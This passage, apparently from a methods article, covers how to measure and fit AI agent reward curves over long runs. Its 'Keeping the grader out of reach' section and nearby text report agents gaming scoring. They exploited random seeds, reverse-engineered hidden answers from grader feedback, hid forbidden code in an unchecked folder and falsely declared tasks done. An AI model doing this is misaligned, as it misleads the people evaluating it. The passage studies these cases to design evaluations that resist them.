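When the versions differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the real share of the lead averages s² / (s² + e²). With both at 0.3 per cent, the best of 100 versions appears to lead the average version by about 1.06 per cent, and on average half of that lead is real.

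The remedy is to measure the winner again and report only the new measurements. These were not used to choose the winner, so their errors average out to zero. Averaging eight timings of every version before choosing the winner also helps, but it only reduces the apparent gain from 0.75 to about 0.27 per cent. To correct the whole curve, researchers have to re-measure every version that set a record. When METR re-measured its NanoGPT runs, the gains of two older models disappeared.

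Running the same questions again won't remove noise that comes from a small set of test questions. The winner may just suit those questions, so it needs to be measured again on different ones. Hu and Tang had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. When 16 questions were used for choosing, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 separate questions. The gap fell to 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. In one experiment that started from good instructions, the 16-question scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0.

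Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and took a tenth as much evaluation as the rest of the run. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not produce better final instructions, so a fresh test mainly removes bias from the reported scores. It doesn't prevent the search from going wrong, and *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) warns that an agent pursuing a noisy score can lose real performance.

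An agent can deliberately exploit noise. *EdgeBench* describes an agent that did this during the development of a task based on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed, which makes a program's random choices repeatable, because more variable results gave it a better chance of one high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

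A long run gives an agent hundreds of chances to find a flaw in the scoring. In another early *EdgeBench* task, the agent had to predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder, and the grader returned the agent's error on each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used these errors to set up equations and solve for the hidden answers, then got a perfect score with a lookup table. The best real physics model scored 0.165. In a third task, the checks against cheating skipped one folder. An agent moved forbidden code there and scored 0.980, while the best legitimate attempt scored 0.121.

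Either trick would look like a breakthrough on a reward curve. Longer runs give the agent more time to find one, so cheating is likely to raise the right-hand end of the curve most, which is the part that matters for forecasts.

*EdgeBench*'s main defence is to keep the grader in a separate environment. The agent works in one container, an isolated set of files and programs, with its own tests but none of the hidden ones. When the agent submits, a server copies its work into a second container, runs the hidden tests there, returns a limited report and deletes that second container. After finding the flaws, the team also made the feedback less detailed, required waiting periods between submissions and tested on several hidden random seeds. It revised or dropped the affected tasks.

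METR added similar protections to NanoGPT after agents cheated on early versions. The agent can edit only one file. A protected program times the run, and another calculates the quality of the trained model's raw predictions, which the agent's code must provide. These protections prevent false times and results, but some agents still wrote brittle code that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a sudden jump in any curve is a good reason to read what the agent did.

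Even with a secure grader, an agent can look better than it would in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Further attempts added 25.2 points when the agents learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for code that a user can test, but less so for a difficult chemistry question. Crediting the best submission also assumes that someone can recognise it. When agents got no feedback, counting only the first or last submission instead of the best lowered success on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical test HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

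### How many runs, and which average

The same agent can behave very differently from run to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had agents attempt each coding problem four times and found that token use varied most on the problems that required the most tokens. In *RelAgent* (2026), which has agents analyse databases, runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 45 minutes on average, plus or minus 49. GPT-5.2 averaged 35 minutes, but the difference means little with so much variation.

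Day-long tasks probably need the most repetition and are the most expensive to repeat. *EdgeBench* used three runs per task and model, and McFadyen and colleagues used five under each feedback condition. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from three runs to twelve only halves it. To exclude lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs solved it.

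The mean and the median can also give curves of different shapes. Suppose the speedup in each of five runs jumps once from 1 to 11, with the jumps at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The mean rises by 2 at each of these steps and looks log-linear, although no run improved gradually. The median stays at 1 until step 100 and then jumps to 11. Plotting the individual runs shows whether they improved gradually or in jumps.

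The Factorio experiment uses the median, which describes a typical run. The mean is better for someone who will launch many runs and benefit from their total. It is also the only useful choice for pass-or-fail results, because the median of five such runs can only be 0 or 1. If the score axis is logarithmic, averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean, which fits that scale. For example, speedups of 2 and 32 have a mean of 17 but a geometric mean of 8.

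Readers often can't check these choices. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 model reports, papers, leaderboards and other sources on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 56 per cent didn't give the number of runs per task, 69 per cent didn't give the token budget and 93 per cent didn't give any limit on cost.

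## How long to let the agent run

Every reward curve ends where the researchers stopped the run, and people often quote its last point as the agent's capability. If the curve is still rising there, the agent would probably have scored higher with more budget. If it is flat, the agent may have reached a plateau, where more budget brings almost no gain, but it may also have quit early, hit a time limit or faced a faulty test. Most studies with budgets large enough to distinguish these cases plot the share of tasks an agent passes. Unlike a speedup, this share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its curve must eventually level off.

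### Budgets that turned out to be too small

In 2026 AISI ran agents with far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow and recorded their scores at every budget up to the limit. The main experiment, by McFadyen and colleagues, used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models attempted tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. An overlapping set of ten models attempted AISI's narrow cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models have since surpassed all of them.

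Agents solved about 8 per cent of the cyber tasks, roughly six of 71, only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software tasks in TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 per cent. AISI doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain.

Of the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench gains more from still larger budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points, so a researcher who stopped at 16 million missed almost nothing. On TerminalBench, going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, an increase of only 37 per cent, added 1.3 points. If the score kept rising with the logarithm of the budget at that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

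A curve that seems to be levelling off can also keep rising. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip across several booking sites. A language model checked each result against a list of about six requirements, and a task counted as complete only if the agent met them all. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of eight models, completing 44.5 per cent of the tasks. All the curves were roughly S-shaped, with slower gains after about step 80. But 39 per cent of Opus's runs had hit the limit, and its score kept rising when the team doubled the limit.

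| Steps allowed | Tasks completed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

The last 20 steps added 9.5 points, more than the 6 points added between steps 100 and 120. Even at 200 steps, 14.5 per cent of runs hit the limit. Jang and colleagues calculated that if all of these had eventually succeeded, the score would have reached 86 per cent. At least 14 per cent of the tasks therefore failed for reasons other than running out of steps.

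Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, reached a real plateau. On 76 of the hardest tasks, it completed one within 100 steps and no more by step 200, while Opus 4.6 rose from about 10 to 64.5 per cent. Only 10.5 per cent of Qwen's runs reached the step limit, so more steps could have raised its score to 11.8 per cent at most. It tended to keep switching between browser tabs without finishing any part of the task. Anthropic has since released several models stronger than Opus 4.6, so these percentages are out of date, but the same check works for any model.

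Time limits cause the same problem on command-line tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18 per cent in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own. The harnesses differed mainly in speed, so when the team raised the limits to as much as 32 times the standard, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

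Some smaller models levelled off with many of the tasks unsolved. The evidence of a plateau is stronger for Gemma 4 31B than for the small Qwen models, which ran out of time on some tasks even at the largest limit.

### Why the average curve rises smoothly

Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI measured how many more. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

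tokens needed = A × (human time)^β

Here A is the number of tokens the agent needs for a task that takes a person one unit of time, and the exponent β is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, the agent needs twice as many tokens when β = 1 and 62 per cent more when β = 0.7.

The fit is loose, and AISI cautions that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The exponent may also be too low. A task that no agent solved within its token limit doesn't appear in the data, so the longest tasks are included only if some agent solved them with relatively few tokens. AISI's rule of thumb implies a higher exponent. It puts an hour-long task at millions of tokens and a week's work at billions, but with β = 1 a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

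*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models with strong human solvers on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The tokens spent per correct answer again grew more slowly than human time. But the models' chance of success fell exponentially with the time humans needed, reaching 50 per cent at a few hours. Reliability was the main limit for these models, so a larger budget for each attempt may not be enough.

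The link between tokens and time helps explain why benchmark averages rise so smoothly. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that would take a person between 1 minute and 10,000 minutes (about four working weeks), with 25 tasks in each tenfold range, spread evenly within it on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that an agent solves each task as soon as it has used 10,000 tokens for each minute the task would take a person.

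| Token budget | Longest task within reach | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 minutes | 25 |
| 1 million | 100 minutes | 50 |
| 10 million | 1,000 minutes | 75 |
| 100 million | 10,000 minutes | 100 |

The average score is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the token budget, although the score on each task jumps from 0 to 1. If β were 0.7, the line would be steeper, because ten times the tokens would be enough for tasks about 27 times as long.

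The shape of the curve therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. If nearly all the tasks took a person between one and two hours, the curve would stay near zero until about 600,000 tokens, climb to the top by 1.2 million and then stay flat. This probably explains part of the S-shape in *Odysseys*, since even its simplest tasks take around 15 steps. When such a curve levels off near the top, it does so because few unsolved tasks remain, and the agent might well have solved longer ones.

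AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports log-linear growth with no plateau for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One of its two exercises has only 32 steps. By April 2026, a newer model, Mythos Preview, was levelling off close to the maximum on that exercise. McFadyen and colleagues found that the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off on it, but at a low score. Both curves meet the same test for a plateau, but Mythos Preview had few steps left to complete, while Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the maximum.

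### Agents that stop before the limit

An agent that stops after three hours gains nothing from a ten-hour limit. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a language model through further training. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post from METR staff, joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, which suggests the agents quit too soon, although an agent may also keep going because its work is already succeeding.

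One model's reward curve can flatten sooner than another's because the model stops working earlier. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, June 2026) set 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated computer with a limit of 100 steps. Opus 4.6 was still improving at the limit, while the GPT models levelled off by step 60 and the Qwen models by step 25. The most common failure was declaring a task done when it wasn't, and the GPT models accounted for 235 of the 354 cases. When they scored zero, they had typically given up after 20 to 30 steps, so their curves are weak evidence about what they could do in 100 steps. Opus and the Qwen models had the opposite problem and kept working on tasks they could no longer rescue.

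The flattest result in AISI's study, on the medical test HealthBench, has a similar explanation. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added 0.3 points, but the agents didn't use the extra tokens. To prevent endless loops, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended every HealthBench run without feedback and 99.5 per cent of those with it.

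The models could produce better answers than their single runs suggest. When the team split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best one, the share of answers above a fixed mark rose from 50 to 78 per cent. The flat curve shows that these agents stopped finding new answers within a single run, not that extra computation doesn't help in medicine.

### Agents that get worse

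Best-so-far curves hide any harm that extra steps do. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, scored the final answer instead. Their benchmark from February, General AgentBench, mixes search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks and gives the agent the tools for all of them at once. The team tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both long since overtaken, and varied the budget for five. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, the scaffold prompted it to keep working until its record of the run reached a set length.

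Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or declined, and some got worse from the start. Their answers to individual tasks switched between right and wrong as the budget grew. Li and colleagues blame the growing record, which interfered with answers the agent had already got right. They also note that each budget was tested in a fresh run, so some of the switching was chance. Forcing agents to continue may itself do harm, because an agent that already has a correct answer can't improve it but might replace it with a wrong one.

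The budgets were also smaller than AISI's. In one search experiment the record grew to at most 128,000 tokens, about the length at which McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold first condensed it and let the agent continue. But poor memory management can't be the whole explanation, because scores still levelled off or fell when Li and colleagues had two models summarise their progress before each turn, or gave them feedback from GPT-5. The feedback did raise the scores, most clearly in coding.

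*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) reported a similar pattern. Agents experimented in three invented worlds, including a laboratory for studying the genetics of aliens with three sets of genes, and then had one chance to state the hidden rules. The team ran GLM-4.5 with limits of 25 to 150 steps, 32 times at each limit. In the genetics laboratory, the model did best with the 25-step limit. In a grid world, its average score peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150.

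That last decline is too small to mean much. Each correct rule is worth 20 points, so one rule in one of the 32 runs changes the average by 0.63, and the whole drop is little more than that. The low scores at every budget are more informative. GLM-4.5 is also well behind current models, and its successor, GLM 5.1, was among the most efficient agents Buchanan and colleagues tested.

Luo and colleagues found that agents settled on an early theory and kept acting on it. Their wording also became more predictable as the run went on. The Factorio agents that repeated one failed command dozens of times had much the same problem. In *UltraHorizon*, agents did better when the scaffold cleared their record once it was nearly full and told them to reread their own notes.

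Longer runs also help less when an agent can't tell whether it is making progress. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and suggests that weak feedback explains the flat medical scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a July study of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, found that scores rose with the budget on one security benchmark but didn't meaningfully improve on a defensive one. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

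### What to check before calling a curve flat

A workable rule is to keep doubling the budget until a full doubling adds less than the smallest gain worth paying for. Many people would instead stop after a fixed number of steps without improvement, but that rule ends good runs too early. Suppose run A on the route planner improves in jumps of 10 per cent. Its exponent is 0.301, so each jump requires the total number of steps to grow by a factor of

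1.1^(1/0.301) ≈ 1.37

The next improvement comes about 37 steps after one at step 100, but about 3,700 steps after one at step 10,000. An engineer who stops after 500 steps without progress would therefore end the run near step 1,950 with a speedup of 10.7, while the full run reaches 19.2. Waiting until the number of steps has doubled since the last improvement avoids this mistake. A real agent improves less regularly, though, so this rule can still end an unlucky run too early.

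Before applying the rule, researchers should count how many runs succeeded and how many ended because the agent quit, hit a limit or triggered a safeguard in the scaffold. If many unfinished runs hit a limit, the curve isn't flat yet, and the calculation from *Odysseys* gives the highest score that a larger budget could achieve. If the agent quit in most of them, it makes sense to tell it to continue or to restart it. The scaffold should save the best result so far so that the agent can't spoil it by continuing.

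The next check is the slope at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the last doubling:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. Growth counts as weak if g is below 1, meaning that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. Each model had 430 TerminalBench runs under each feedback condition, so whether its growth counts as weak depends on one or two runs. FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had only 60 runs, so a single success during the last doubling gives a slope of 5.5.

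The result of this test also depends on the choice of score. If run A continued along the same line, its share of running time saved would count as flat after about a million steps, even though its speedup would keep doubling.

Li and colleagues allow for chance by comparing the same tasks at neighbouring budgets. They take the change in score on each task, average the changes to get d, and estimate the standard error s by repeatedly resampling the tasks. A doubling or smaller increase counts as a gain only if

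d − 1.645s > 0

apart from a small correction for having sampled the tasks from a larger set. For the model Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, the gains passed this test up to 112,000 tokens but not from there to 128,000, so they put the plateau at 112,000.

Failing this test doesn't show that the gain is zero. If a fifth of the 189 tasks changed from right to wrong or the reverse, the average gain would have to exceed about five points to pass. A safer test for a plateau is whether d + 1.645s, the other end of the range, is smaller than the least gain that would matter. With few tasks, that will often be impossible to show, and whether the curve is flat will remain unknown. The budgets tested also need to cover a wide range. *Proof of Time* found that GPT models tended to level off sooner than Claude models, but it only tested limits from 15 to 50 messages.

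Someone also has to check that the unsolved tasks are solvable. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in the earlier version of Terminal-Bench, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Repairs raised pass rates on five tasks from 15 per cent or less to over 50 per cent, an improvement that no increase in budget would have revealed.

Researchers need to recheck the limit for each new model, because it may keep improving at budgets where an older one stopped. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while their successors generally kept improving at larger budgets. A limit set where last year's agents stopped improving may therefore be too low for this year's.

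## Choosing a formula for the curve and testing it

The slope at the end of a run shows whether more budget was still helping. To predict what an agent would score with six times the budget, researchers need a formula for the whole curve. In *EdgeBench*, released in July 2026, ByteDance's Seed team found that average scores follow an S-shaped curve so closely that it called the pattern a scaling law. This curve fits the first 12 hours well, but several other formulas fit almost as well, and adding a few more hours of data can change the maximum score that the S-shaped curve implies by many points.

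### 134 tasks, twelve hours each

The tasks cover science and machine learning (39), software (36), optimisation (19), professional work such as finance and law (19), formal mathematical proof (13) and games (8). In one task, the agent has to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave signal from raw detector data. Human experts worked an average of 57.2 hours on each task for which the team recorded their time. The team chose tasks on which no current agent could get the maximum score, and left out those that depend mainly on vision.

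Five models attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and the other three in Claude Code. These 2,010 runs took about 24,000 hours, and longer runs and side experiments brought the total to about 38,000. The table gives each model's average best-so-far score out of 100.

| Hours | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
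|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

When an agent tried to stop early, the scaffold prompted it to keep working. This removes one cause of flattening that is unrelated to the difficulty of the remaining problems. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured that cause on *AutoLab*, where agents can stop at any time. The slope of an average curve is the share of runs still working multiplied by the rate at which those runs are improving. Between the early and late parts of the time limit, the share still working fell from 81 to 44 per cent, which accounted for 28 per cent of the flattening on a logarithmic scale. A formula fitted to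 those curves would therefore partly describe when agents stop working.

### The log-sigmoid

The team's formula is

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

where S is the average score after t hours. Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, tmid is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and β = 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 54 after nine. Getting from 54 to 57 takes another ten hours.

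If x is the share of the ceiling reached so far, S / Smax, the formula can be rearranged as

x / (1 − x) = (t / tmid)^β

The left side is the ratio of what the agent has gained to what it could still gain, and doubling the time multiplies this ratio by 2^β.

The curve contains the simpler patterns from earlier sections as special cases. The percentage gain in score for one per cent more time is

m = β(1 − x)

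Long before the midpoint, x is close to 0 and m is close to β, so the curve looks like a power law. Around the midpoint, the curve is nearly straight when plotted against log time, so growth looks log-linear. Long after the midpoint, it looks like a plateau. Two research teams could therefore observe different parts of the same curve, and one could report a power law while the other reports a log-linear law.

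### How much a near-perfect fit is worth

The team fitted the log-sigmoid to each model's 12-hour average and got an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The formula also suited each of the six task families, though averages over fewer tasks were noisier. In longer experiments, four models worked on 80 tasks for 28 hours and two worked on 18 tasks for 72 hours. Every fit in these longer runs had an R² of at least 0.993.

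These R² values are weak evidence for the formula, because almost any smooth rising curve would get a high R² on this data. Best-so-far scores can't fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out most of the jumps. Neighbouring points are also not independent, since the best score at hour eight depends on what the agent had achieved by hour seven.

A log-linear line, which has no ceiling and can't bend, is a useful comparison. Fitted to the six scores in the table, it has an R² of 0.97 for Opus 4.8, 0.994 for GPT-5.5 and 0.999 for GLM-5.1. The R² for Opus is high even though the line visibly misses two of the scores, by nearly a point at two hours and a full point at four hours.

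The longer experiments are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the team refitted the formula to the full 28 or 72 hours, which let the parameters adjust to the later scores. A good fit then means that some log-sigmoid describes the data, not that the one fitted at hour 12 would have predicted hour 72.

### A theory of why the curve is S-shaped

A formula is easier to trust outside the data if there is a reason for it to hold. The team's theory treats a task's score as a collection of small units, such as passing one test or proving one lemma. Let μᵢ be the share of the attainable score that unit i is worth, and let nᵢ be 1 if the agent has earned it and 0 if not. The share earned so far is

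x = Σ μᵢnᵢ

The main assumption is that earning one unit makes others easier to earn. A program has to run before anyone can debug it, and a proved lemma can be used in the next proof. Kᵢⱼ measures how much having unit j helps the agent earn unit i. In each small interval of progress, the chance of earning a missing unit i is proportional to the total help from units the agent already has, η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼnⱼ, where η is a constant that converts help into progress. The agent never loses a unit it has earned.

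Multiplying each missing unit's chance by its value and adding them up gives the expected growth:

dx/du = η Σ (i missing) Σ (j earned) μᵢKᵢⱼ

Here u measures progress through the task and is not yet the time on a clock. The double sum depends on exactly which units the agent has, which would be impossible to track. The team therefore assumes that help is well mixed, so that the total flowing from earned to missing units depends only on how much of the score is in each group. It is then about κ times x times (1 − x), where κ is another constant, and

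dx/du = βx(1 − x), with β = ηκ

Growth is slow at the start because the agent has little to build on, fastest when x is one half, and slow again at the end because little reward is left to earn.

The remaining step is to connect u to time. The team assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of material the agent has to search by a constant factor. The search needed to reach difficulty r then grows like e^(hr), where h sets how fast it grows. An agent that searches at a steady rate completes an amount proportional to t, so the difficulty it has reached grows like (1/h) ln t. Progress through the task therefore goes with the logarithm of time:

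dx/d log t = βx(1 − x)

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) and integrating gives

ln(x / (1 − x)) = β ln(t / tmid)

which is the log-sigmoid.

The derivation is sound if its assumptions hold, but several are doubtful for real tasks. For example, the assumption that help is well mixed fails when one bottleneck blocks everything after it. *EdgeBench* lists this among the ways the theory can fail, along with tasks where a few large units account for most of the score and environments with fixed delays, such as data that refreshes once a day. It also warns that longer runs may bring new units within reach, which would move the ceiling.

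### What averaging does to single tasks

Scores on single tasks rarely follow the formula closely. In the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5's score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose about five points between hours one and four, then more than seven in the next hour, after GPT-5.5 recalibrated its model of the two orbiting objects. On a task about proving a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both averaged 50.6 after six hours. By hour 12, GPT-5.5 had reached 75.1, while Opus was still at 50.6. No formula fitted to the first six hours of that task could have predicted both outcomes from the score alone.

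The team found that the fit improved steadily as it averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134. Its theory explains this by treating each task as a jagged version of the same S-curve. For the average to be a log-sigmoid too, the tasks must have similar midpoints and similar speeds. The reason is that the average of x(1 − x) over tasks is not the same as x(1 − x) for the average task:

average of x(1 − x) = x̄(1 − x̄) − variance of x across tasks

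where x̄ is the average of x. Suppose the agent has finished half the tasks and not started on the rest. The average is then 0.5, where the formula predicts the fastest growth, but none of the tasks is growing.

A simpler explanation doesn't require units to help one another. Suppose each task's score jumps once, at its own time, as in the previous section's imaginary benchmark. If the jump times follow a log-logistic distribution, the average score across tasks is exactly a log-sigmoid.

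In the jump explanation, β describes how widely the tasks differ in difficulty, whereas in the team's theory it describes how quickly the agent builds on its own work. The average curve can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Under the jump explanation, adding a few very hard tasks would change β even if the agent stayed the same.

### Other curves that fit almost as well

The team compared the log-sigmoid with three other S-curves, each with three parameters, and with the two-parameter log-linear line. It measured each formula's typical error in points on the 100-point scale, pooled over the 12-, 28- and 72-hour data.

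The log-probit curve, which is the cumulative form of the bell curve plotted against log time, had an error of 0.398, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A log-probit curve would arise if the difficulty of a task were the product of many independent factors. The log-Gompertz curve, which biologists use for tumour growth, had an error of 0.402 and rises fastest at 37 per cent of its ceiling. The Weibull curve had an error of 0.404. In its simplest form, it describes an agent that learns nothing and makes independent attempts until one succeeds.

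The team acknowledges that differences of about 0.01 points are far too small to choose between these explanations. It prefers the log-sigmoid because of the theory behind it, and because agents that kept their work did better than agents that had to start again in an experiment examined in the next section. In *Seer* (2026), a study of how classification programs learn from examples, formulas of equal complexity likewise fitted the data about equally well.

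The team suggests distinguishing the log-sigmoid from the Weibull by where growth is fastest on a log-time axis, which is at half the ceiling for the log-sigmoid and at about 63 per cent for the Weibull. This would be hard to check with these runs because it depends on the first hour, when there are few scores. By the calculation below, Opus 4.8 reached half its ceiling after about 47 minutes and 70 per cent by hour two. In the gravitational-wave run, for example, automatic scoring took place only every 30 minutes.

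The log-linear line fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717. Part of the gap comes from the line having one fewer parameter, but for most models the average did flatten even against log time. This flattening is evidence that the curve bends, but not yet that it has a ceiling, because the team did not test a curve that slows down without ever levelling off.

The choice of tasks also affects the bend. Zheng and colleagues calculated from the 51 public tasks that 31 to 43 per cent of each model's gain between hours two and 12 came after hour six. If scores rose linearly with log time, that share would be ln 2 / ln 6, or 39 per cent. It was 42 to 43 per cent for the two GPT models, so their scores on these tasks did not slow overall against log time between hours two and 12.

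### Predicting the next few hours

Forecasting is a harder test than fitting, because the parameters can't adjust to scores left out of the fit. The team fitted the log-sigmoid to scores from the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict scores for the rest of the 12 hours. The typical error was below one point for all five models.

An error of up to one point is small on a 100-point scale but larger relative to the gains being predicted, since the five averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours six and 12. The forecast also covers less than one doubling of the time, and predictions from different formulas would differ little over so short a stretch.

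A rough version of the test confirms this. A log-sigmoid through each model's scores at two, four and six hours predicts the 12-hour score with errors between 0.5 and 1.4 points, and 0.8 on average. A straight line through the four- and six-hour scores, with time on a log scale, also has an average error of 0.8. These fits are cruder than the team's, which use the whole recorded curve. Even so, a good forecast over this range is no reason to prefer a formula with a ceiling to one without.

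### Predicting hour 72

The formulas separate when the forecast reaches further. Take Opus 4.8's scores of 39.0 at two hours, 48.1 at six and 51.3 at 12. Three points are just enough to determine the three parameters of a log-sigmoid. Rearranging the formula gives

Smax / S − 1 = (tmid / t)^β

so the method is to try values of Smax until both pairs of neighbouring points give the same β. With Smax = 55.4, the left side is 0.4205, 0.1518 and 0.0799. The two estimates of β are then

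ln(0.4205 / 0.1518) / ln 3 ≈ 0.93

ln(0.1518 / 0.0799) / ln 2 ≈ 0.93

They agree, so the ceiling is about 55.4. The midpoint is 2 × 0.4205^(1/0.93), or about 0.79 hours. At 72 hours the formula gives

55.4 / (1 + (0.79 / 72)^0.93) ≈ 54.6

The log-linear line and the power law each need only two scores to fit, here 39.0 at two hours and 51.3 at 12 hours. Time increases sixfold between those scores, and another sixfold increase gives 72 hours. The log-linear line adds 12.3 points for each sixfold increase, so it predicts 63.6 at 72 hours. The power law multiplies the score by 51.3 / 39.0 each time, so it predicts 67.5.

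The table adds the other S-curves, drawn through the same three points as the log-sigmoid.

| Formula | Typical error in the team's fits | Opus 4.8 at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.404 | 53.0 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 54.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | 54.6 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | 54.9 |
| Log-linear | 0.717 | 63.6 |
| Power law | not compared | 67.5 |

The four S-curves are within two points of one another, so the choice among them hardly matters, but assuming a ceiling makes a difference of nine points or more.

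Both formulas underestimate the six-hour score. The log-linear line through the other two points gives 46.5 and the power law gives 46.1, while the actual score was 48.1. Neither formula captures the slowdown in gains per doubling that had already happened, so their forecasts for hour 72 are probably too high. But the 12-hour data can't rule out that the slowdown stops there. If Opus kept gaining 3.2 points per doubling of time, as it did between hours six and 12, it would reach 59.6 by hour 72.

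The choice of formula even changes which model is predicted to be ahead at 72 hours. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 55.0 with a log-sigmoid, slightly above Opus, and 60.0 with a log-linear line, well below Opus. The team's 72-hour runs can't show which model would be ahead, because they cover only 18 of the 134 tasks.

### Ceilings estimated too early

People are more likely to quote Smax than any other parameter, since it sounds like the best score a model could ever reach. It is also the least certain parameter while the curve is still rising. The table gives estimates of Smax for each model, each from a log-sigmoid through three scores. Columns further to the right use later scores.

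| Model | Score at 12 h | Ceiling from 2, 4 and 6 h | Ceiling from 2, 4 and 8 h | Ceiling from 2, 6 and 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 44.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 53.6 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

Adding six more hours of data changed the estimated ceiling by between 3 and 21 points, raising it for three models and lowering it for two. GPT-5.4's large drop may be partly due to its service interruptions after hour six. The same early curves predicted the 12-hour scores to within 1.4 points, so a formula can forecast the next few hours well and still provide almost no reliable information about the ceiling.

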